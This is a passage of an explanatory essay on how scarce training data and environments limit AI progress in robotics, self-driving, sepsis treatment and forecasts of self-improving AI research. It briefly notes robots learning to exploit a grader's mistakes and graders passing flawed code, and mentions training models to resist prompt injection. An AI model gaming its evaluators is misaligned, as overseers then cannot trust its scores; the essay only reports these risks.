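The simulated data accounts for only part of that difference. The researchers trained a model with exactly the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on their simulated data. It clearly beat π0 but reached only 46.5%, close enough to π0.5's result that the difference could be due to chance. MolmoBot's additional 33 points must therefore come mainly from its design and training. Even so, simulated data worked at least as well as a large body of real data on these tasks.

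The evidence that varied environments help is weaker than one might expect from the figure of 94,200. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, told Understanding AI that the team had bet on diversity to overcome the sim-to-real gap. But when the researchers increased the number of environments while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed, real-world performance hardly changed, although adding demonstrations did help. Each environment already contained several rooms, so even the smallest set may have been varied enough for simple grasping.

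Opening doors transferred less well. A specialist version of the model opened 77.7% of simulated doors but succeeded in only two of nine real trials, partly because the robot had hardware faults. The researchers limited the project to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides. They list cloth-like materials and tasks that depend on complicated contact as open problems, and say reliable use may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

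### Collecting human and robot experience

The alternative is to record the real world. In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while the system records each movement. The largest open collection of this kind comes from Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. It contains about 3,500 hours of work by two-armed robots on 195 tasks, including folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets.

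That is probably far too little for a general-purpose robot. Allshire and colleagues used a private collection of 7,000 hours in their development tests. Their best design for each task fully succeeded 73.5% of the time at throwing away bottles, 34.7% at loading a dish rack and 2% at turning mugs the right way up.

Companies have gathered much more, often by recording people instead of robots. Understanding AI reports that in May a startup called Shift offered free apartment cleaning in New York so that it could film its cleaners at work and sell the recordings. *EgoScale* (2026) used 20,854 hours of first-person video and found that prediction error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling of the data therefore reduces error by about the same amount, but requires twice as much additional data as the previous doubling. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used more than 100,000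 hours of real-world manipulation data.

In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the company Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of data, growing by 10,000 hours a week, and declared robotics "No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours. Generalist's *GEN-1* describes a model trained first on data from people wearing inexpensive recording devices and then on about one hour of robot data per task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), it succeeded 99% of the time. The previous model averaged 64%, and a version trained without the human data averaged 19%.

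The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people can replace much of the robot data. The further rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because the new model also had better training methods and more computing power. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it says some other tasks did not reach 99%. Each new task still needed its own hour of robot data, so the claim that data is no longer a limit seems premature.

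Others in the industry still see a severe shortage. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites an estimate by the firm GF Securities that practical robots need at least 10 million hours of data and that the world has less than 5% of that, or less than 500,000 hours. Generalist says it has 500,000 hours alone, so the estimate probably leaves out some private data. Nobody has established that 10 million hours is the right target. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need about 18 years to reach it, though the company says its collection is speeding up. China has opened more than 70 centres for training robots.

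Skild AI doubts that real robot data can ever be enough for the first stage of training. Its *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) argues that robots need trillions of examples, and that reaching 100 trillion would take years even if everyone on Earth helped. That is about 12,500 examples per person, or more than three years at ten a day. The company therefore planned to train first on simulation and internet video, then on real robot data. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told the newsletter Understanding AI that a model that adapts to enough simulated bodies and environments will also adapt to the real world. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

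The argument depends on robots needing trillions of examples, and Generalist's results give some reason to doubt that they do. Skild's own practice is also less one-sided than its argument. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, reports that the company combines simulation, human video, teleoperation and recordings from special gloves. Pathak said that no single source was good enough and that simulation still differed from reality. He also said the model can learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one video. It flipped a pancake although the company found no flipping in its training data, but he did not consider it ready for homes.

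### Robots that collect their own data

Robots could eventually produce their own training data while doing useful work, which would make them self-improving, much like AlphaZero. Pathak calls the obstacle a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it widely, but making it useful probably takes a lot of data.

The loop works on a small scale. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and making tea. The robots shared one model, which trained on their successes and failures and on occasional human corrections. After a few hours of real-world practice, it succeeded in 95% of attempts on average. But the model still depended on people, who collected its initial data and stepped in when the robots got into trouble. The eight tasks in this supervised trial also covered much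 less variety than a robot would face in a home.

Scoring is another limit. *Physical AI* (2026) finds that such loops have worked best where success is easy to check. A robot can tell whether it is holding an object by sensing its own grip, but it can't as easily tell whether it has cleaned a kitchen properly. People or trained models have to judge tasks like cleaning, and the robot may learn to exploit a trained model's mistakes.

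### Cars: feedback at the speed of traffic

Self-driving cars can learn from simulators, recorded journeys and public roads, but they lack a quick and safe way to experience rare dangers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a comparison by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI. They argue that self-driving cars took a similar path to AlphaZero but needed decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly developers can try something and learn from the result.

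A calculation by Kalra and Paddock in *Driving to Safety* (2016) shows how slow the feedback can be. Suppose fatal crashes happen at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate, so n has to be about 3/λ. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

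n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the test, and any fatal crash would extend it. A major software update might also make some of the earlier miles irrelevant.

Less serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. By September 2025, cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculated that the cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. At the human rate, one would expect only about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so the record provides much less evidence about fatal crashes.

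The lack of data has slowed the deployment of self-driving cars but has not prevented it. Google began its project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Driverless taxis also operate commercially in several Chinese cities.

Mistakes on the road can interrupt learning as well as harm people. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024. Even Waymo's long record did not cover every situation, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

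Simulation has removed some of the delay. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers for 1.6 billion kilometres without any human driving data. This took less than ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. The drivers then outperformed earlier systems on three standard tests. But those tests were also simulations, and the drivers received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of detecting the vehicles in camera images.

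Safety is only part of the reason self-driving cars took longer to develop than chess programs. Developers also had to build reliable sensors, interpret the sensor data and get permission to operate. The learning method matters too. Transformer points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less feedback from the road.

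### Hospitals: records without an environment

A hospital cannot let a program try treatments at random, so researchers usually start from records of the treatments doctors gave. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, used records of about 17,000 admissions. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and treatments into 25 combinations of doses. For each group, a program called the AI Clinician then estimated which combination would give the best chance of survival, with a new choice every four hours. In records from other hospitals, death rates were lowest among patients whose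 doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the records leave out many of the reasons for a doctor's decision. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data, but doctors can see at the bedside that half of them are much sicker. The doctors give a drug to 40 of the 50 sicker patients and to 10 of the others. The drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth, from 50% to 40% for the sicker patients and from 10% to 8% for the others.

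| | Patients | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 40 sicker, 10 less sick | 16 + 0.8 | 34% |
| Not given the drug | 10 sicker, 40 less sick | 5 + 4 | 18% |

The drug seems to almost double the risk of death, so a program that learns from these records would avoid it. A million more records would only make the program more confident. The same problem can make a recommendation look good if doctors happen to follow it more often in patients who were likely to survive anyway.

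Testing the new policy on old records is also difficult because few patients are likely to have received every dose it recommends. If doctors chose the recommended doses half the time, they would match all 18 decisions over three days for only about one patient in 262,000. Researchers therefore have to give some patients much more weight than others, and the estimate may depend on very few of them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues raise this concern in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019). The records also contain no data on treatments that doctors never tried.

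Later tests have given mixed results. In *Assuring the Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of clearly dangerous decision. The AI Clinician made three of the four less often than doctors did, and a penalty in training made it safer still. But in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that the results depended heavily on the scoring method. In some cases random policies appeared to beat the trained ones.

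A narrower question may be easier to answer from records. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a program to decide only when to add one drug, vasopressin. They tested its rule on records of more than 10,000 patients from over 200 other hospitals. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had about 19% lower odds of dying, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Unrecorded differences could still explain some or all of this result. A randomized trial of vasopressin by Russell and colleagues (2008) found no significant reduction in deaths, but it did not test this timing rule.

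Some parts of medicine have better training environments. In 2008 American regulators accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin systems. Doctors can measure blood sugar many times a day, and its response to insulin is comparatively well understood. In sepsis, however, doctors observe the most important outcome only once per patient, often weeks after treatment. A randomized trial could show whether a treatment policy works, but it would include far too few patients to train one by trial and error.

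### What the comparison suggests

| Case | Environment | What was missing | How developers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Exact rules | Nothing essential | Used computing power |
| AlphaStar | The game itself | Early successes | Imitated human games |
| AlphaProof | Exact proof checker | Formal problems | Translated ordinary ones |
| Walking robots | Good simulators | Exact motor and ground behaviour | Measured motors, varied conditions |
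| Robots handling objects | Rough simulators | Touch, materials, demonstrations | Recorded people and robots |
| Cars | Simulators and roads | Rare dangerous events | Drove for years |
| Sepsis treatment | Records only | Doctors' reasons, untried treatments | Narrowed the question, but still lack trials |

Progress came fastest where a system could easily make many attempts and get an accurate result from each. A shortage of tasks or examples was easier to overcome than a shortage of accurate results. Developers could get more tasks and examples by translating problems or recording people at work, but they could not calculate how a fabric they had not measured would fold or how a patient would have responded to a different dose.

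Seven cases cannot establish this as a rule. They differ in many other ways, including how much money companies spent and how clearly anyone could define success. They are also all famous, and AlphaZero is famous because it worked. A list of successes in exact environments and disappointments elsewhere would show this pattern even if the environment made little difference.

A fast environment with exact rules does not guarantee success, and some systems have succeeded without one. NetHack, an old and very complicated computer game, runs quickly and has exact rules, yet hand-written programs beat trained ones in a 2021 competition, and no entrant came close to finishing the game. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a system trained mainly on old sensor records had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by 40%. Engineers could test its recommendations there without putting anyone in danger.

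A fairer comparison starts with cases that researchers chose before they knew the results. The Atari games come close, because researchers settled on a standard set of old video games and kept reporting scores on all of them. In 2015 a DeepMind system reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of correct moves before earning any points. No single system beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the expanded set until Agent57 did in 2020. All of these games had exact and inexpensive environments, so the five-year delay had other causes, including the rarity of early success in games like Montezuma's Revenge.

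Walking and handling objects are also useful to compare, because the same companies often work on both with the same robots and simulators. Money, talent and hardware therefore explain less of the gap in progress between these two skills than of the gap between chess and medicine. But handling objects requires more kinds of skill as well as more accurate simulated physics, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the environment.

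## Forecasts: will missing data slow AI that builds AI?

AI systems already help build their successors and the environments used to train them. Researchers disagree about whether a lack of data would still matter much if AI did all of this work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened yet. One forecast of what would follow is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems inside a data centre would improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips grew only slowly. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms.

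Whether progress speeds up depends on a number that forecasters call r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. But the improved AI also does research twice as fast, so the doublings come at a steady pace. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. That is 21% less time if r is 1.5, and 26% more if r is 0.75.

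Forethought concedes that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, because some new algorithms only help in bigger training runs. That would halve r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, and could prevent an explosion altogether. Forethought's more optimistic conclusion is only about data.

### Forethought's argument

The argument has four main premises:

1. Better software produces the same abilities from less compute and less data, so an explosion does not need an ever-growing supply of data.
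2. Good data will become harder to make, but this will slow every step by about the same proportion.
3. AI researchers will find a way of learning that needs no more data than people do, and it will work outside the data centre.
4. The world will supply the modest amount of data that such a system needs.

Forethought applies them to three phases. In the first, AI catches up with human AI researchers, and a lack of data might delay this significantly. Code is plentiful, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. Skills learned through reinforcement learning also still carry over to new tasks only to a limited extent. Companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

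The second phase, the explosion, begins when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Together, the AIs and humans might then work ten times as fast as the humans alone. Forethought expects data to be less of a problem in this phase because AI companies do AI research themselves. They can see where a model fails at that research and write new demonstrations, tests and environments.

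In the third phase, AI learns the other jobs in the economy. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of recorded work to learn from for that job. Businesses might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay a business more than its data is worth to it, or train a model that only that business may use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

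Three hundred years of experience is a lot for a person, but not for today's AI. The robotics company Generalist has already gathered about 250 working years of manipulation data, and its robots still needed an extra hour of data for each new task. The third phase therefore depends entirely on the third premise.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought expects two things to slow the explosion, one of which it calls the human-quality ceiling. This is roughly the best data that companies can easily get from experts or from things people have made. Examples near the ceiling include a recording of an expert designing an experiment and an environment in which a model must recreate a complicated program that people wrote. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build example financial models.

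To get above the ceiling, AI has to make better examples than any it has seen. It can do this by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result, or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. AlphaZero produced such data for chess. Doing so will be harder where no program can distinguish an excellent answer from a good one.

How much the ceiling matters depends on how much past progress came from better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models, pairing model designs with public datasets from different years. They compared how much compute the models needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted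 for about two-thirds of the improvement.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also concludes that most software progress may come from data quality, although it warns that changing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of total software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experience of training models.

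This complicates forecasts that extrapolate from past software progress. Much of the improvement in public datasets came from better filtering, which can only select from what people have already written. But the experiment may exaggerate the role of data in frontier models. Patel and Han point out that large models can learn from lower-quality text, so careful selection helps them less. They also note that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. AI systems could also run filtering experiments themselves, so progress from filtering might speed up before it runs out.

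Forethought adds that data in many subjects is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those subjects hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

### Learning techniques that nobody has written about

The other thing that could slow progress is a lack of data about AI's own discoveries. Today's models have learned a lot about the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because current models need examples of an idea in many different contexts to learn it. An AI that matched human researchers on today's techniques might fall behind them on its own inventions.

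Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write the missing tutorials and programs, but that would take compute, and synthetic data alone often works less well than a mix that includes human writing. A company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some good ones. The tax disappears once AI can learn a new idea from as little material as a person needs.

The problem could be circular, because the discovery that would end the tax may itself be a new paradigm. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, suggested in a discussion that AI might stall because further progress needs fundamentally new techniques that existing AI may be unable to invent. Zhang Yaqi reported the discussion in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?").

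### Slower steps that still get shorter

Forethought would be surprised if the two brakes more than doubled the length of the explosion. That figure is a guess, but there is a clear argument that progress would keep accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, each step is still shorter than the one before by the same proportion as without the delay.

The argument works only if the delay is proportional. The table gives the length of later doublings in months, assuming that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and r is 1.5.

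| | 1st | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of data | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Every step takes six extra months | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 |

With a fixed delay, progress still speeds up, but no step can take less than six months. If the first step instead took 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, and that multiple grew by 26% with each step, progress would not accelerate and every doubling would take 18 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, another Forethought essay, argues that growth can head towards infinity in a limited time, as in the most extreme forecasts, only if the time needed to go around the feedback loop quickly approaches zero.

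A company that can get all its data from its own research might avoid fixed delays. One that has to wait for a clinical trial, a harvest or a year of sales cannot. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe this kind of limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and the other 10% doesn't speed up, the whole project goes only about nine times as fast:

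1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90/100) ≈ 9.2

Even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above ten. The workshop's participants also discussed three other possibilities. Improvements might compound into explosive progress, compound too weakly to sustain progress, or keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Trained models often fail outside the tasks they were trained on, but Forethought argues that this doesn't count against its third premise, because a learning algorithm is different from the model it produces. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can train a network for either game. Engineers developed the Transformer for language and then found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, and people now use it to learn string theory.

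These examples show that one algorithm can be useful in many fields, but they are weaker evidence that an algorithm will need little data in all of them. A Transformer can control a robot, but it still needs a lot of robot data. AlphaZero's method could master Go because it had an exact simulator to practise on, which the sepsis records don't provide. The examples are also a somewhat biased sample, since the Transformer is famous partly because it transferred so well, and few people remember the methods that didn't.

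Humans are the best example in support of Forethought's argument because people learn unfamiliar jobs quickly. But human learning evolved in a messy physical and social world and later turned out to work on tidy problems such as algebra. Forethought's argument depends on transfer in the other direction, from digital tasks with quick, clear feedback to work where feedback is slow and ambiguous. An algorithm could, for example, come to rely on retrying immediately.

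Forethought proposes a sensible test. Researchers would develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. They would also try it on a few real jobs and keep revising it until it worked. Being able to tailor the method to modern work gives them an advantage over evolution, which never aimed at such work. Success on very different digital tasks would make success elsewhere more likely, but Millidge is wary of that inference. Zhang reports that Millidge, when asked what would best explain there being no intelligence explosion by 2036, suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still face a sim-to-real gap.

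### Reed's argument

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, made the opposing case in May 2026. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues from these premises:

1. AI becomes good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
3. A more efficient learner cannot learn from data that does not exist.
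4. Simulation cannot fill the gap, because nobody knows enough about the task to simulate it correctly.

An isolated AI would therefore get better mainly at its own tests. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful when people make it their target.

Reed's second premise depends on the difference between doing a task and writing about it. A computer program is text, so a model that learns to predict code is practising programming. Most other jobs leave behind only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Anthropic's Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but, in Reed's experience, isn't great at playing it.

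The fourth premise has two parts. The first is that an AI that does not understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation of the task is right. Automatic graders already pass many code changes that human maintainers would reject, and a simulated election campaign would be much harder to check. The second part, which Reed calls more speculative, follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that some information arises only when people act on it. For example, nobody, possibly including the buyers themselves, knows exactly how buyers will respond to a new product until it is on sale.

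Good evidence from current systems supports the first premise. In the SPICE experiments, training on mathematics documents did little to improve general reasoning. Reed also cites Mechanize's account of an engineer who spent a week correcting a single weakness in a leading model. But this evidence is about present training methods, which Forethought expects AI to replace.

The argument from markets doesn't rule out superhuman skill. Human managers can't know in advance how customers will react either, so an AI would only have to guess better or correct its mistakes sooner to outperform them. But as Reed argues, there is a limit to what such a system could learn before it dealt with any customers.

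### Who will make the missing environments?

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise is the main limit on this work. One of the company's projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The project needs people who are very good at inventing such attacks, and the number available to hire is limited. McIntyre said that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop", though this could eventually change.

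McIntyre sells expert work and so has a reason to call it scarce. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire but had more trouble checking the experts' work. The accounts may differ simply because they concern different fields, since there are far more accountants than top specialists in prompt injection.

AI may also be able to do more of this work itself. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a frontier AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have made. They do not say how good these environments were. If most of them were sound, the supply of experts would matter much less, at least for tasks that a program can check.

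### Would learning from less data be enough?

People learn from far less data than language models do. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood. A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is 100,000 times as much as a person gets if the model trains on 20 trillion, and a million times as much if it trains on 200 trillion.

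Bigger models alone cannot close this gap. In the scaling laws from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a model's prediction error is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a compute budget optimally, the term for model size is about 82% as large as the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by 82% without raising the error. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of

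1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Reducing the amount of data needed much further would require a different way of learning. Forethought suggests several routes, including new training algorithms, better learning within a single session, and synthetic data based on a few real examples. It also admits that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved.

Even if AI researchers did find such a method, Reed is right that it could learn nothing from an empty dataset. But Forethought's plan includes collecting new data after the explosion. If a job now needs a million hours of recordings and a better learner needs only a thousand, 100 people could provide enough by recording 10 hours each.

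So greater sample efficiency doesn't refute Reed's claim that an isolated AI would lack real-world skills, but it could shorten the isolation. The two sides differ about how long collecting the data would take. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, AI would need months of recordings to begin with. Reed predicts that the first attempt would fail and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still, and expects such delays to add several years.

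Some skills also depend on results that arrive slowly. Toner and colleagues call this the problem of serial experimentation, where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next. Even a system that learns everything possible from a five-year trial has to wait five years for the results.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became less convinced during 2026 that missing data would slow AI development. *The sample efficiency black hole* had argued that models need huge numbers of expert examples for every skill, and earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

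Part of the reason is evidence from inside AI companies. Patel cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their daily use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. This shows how much the researchers rely on AI, though not how much faster they make discoveries.

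Mathematics made the bigger difference. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI still shows little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works, so persistent trial and error and combining known ideas may be enough.

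The comparison is imperfect because a proof checker gives a certain answer with little compute, while an AI experiment uses scarce compute, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that AI research is not a closed world like Go and that much of it consists of examining data and following hunches. In one project, a small set of examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics, and an AI that optimised a single score might not have tried it.

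Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that good measures of progress also depend on data and environments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that machine learning researchers made most past gains in pretraining data without expertise in other subjects. This answers Wu's objection fairly well for pretraining, but less well for environments that an accountant or a surgeon must check.

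### What the forecasters expect

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, shortened its timelines after METR's report. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that group, and Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize researchers who argued for more expensive training tasks.

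| Forecaster | Forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance before 2029 of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of the same; full automation most likely around 2040 |
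| John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | AI better than top experts at all work done on a computer in three to four years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |

These forecasts are not independent, because several people changed their minds in response to the same METR report. That report measured progress on well-specified tasks, where Reed would also expect AI to improve. Some sceptics, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, attribute Anthropic's progress to its fast-growing spending on compute, whereas METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research.

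### Where the two sides could be proved wrong

Forethought and Reed agree that today's models learn inefficiently and that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. They disagree about what happens afterwards, and different observations should change each one's view.

| Question | Evidence against Forethought | Evidence against Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Do skills carry over between kinds of work? | Every new kind of work keeps needing its own environments | A model does a job well although its developers gave it no practice at that job |
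| Do efficient learning methods transfer? | A method that learns new games in hours still needs vast data for office work | A method developed only on digital tasks learns a real job from as little experience as a person |
| How long does collecting data take? | Years, despite heavy spending | A few months of recordings |
| Do a company's own tests reflect real ability? | Scores rise but customers see little improvement | Both rise together, even in work where nobody has used the model before |

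Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain contrary evidence as temporary. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side saw a lack of general intelligence and the other saw poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. The evidence would be more useful if both sides said beforehand how much improvement they expected and by when. The report recommends tracking whether sample efficiency improves as AI takes over more research, how much training in simulation helps in real use, and how well automated data collection works.

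No automated research company exists yet, so experiments cannot test one. We can still use arguments to work out what would follow if one existed, and to find hidden conditions, such as that Forethought's argument depends on delays being proportional. But arguments are a poor way to estimate quantities, and neither essay establishes whether the delay would be three months or ten years.

Experiments provide numbers, but only for the systems that researchers test. Patel and Han found that better data had mattered about twice as much as better models on a logarithmic scale, but they measured this only in small models and only for pretraining. To apply their result to an AI that designs its own successor, a forecaster has to assume that this ratio will hold for much larger models and for methods that nobody has invented yet.
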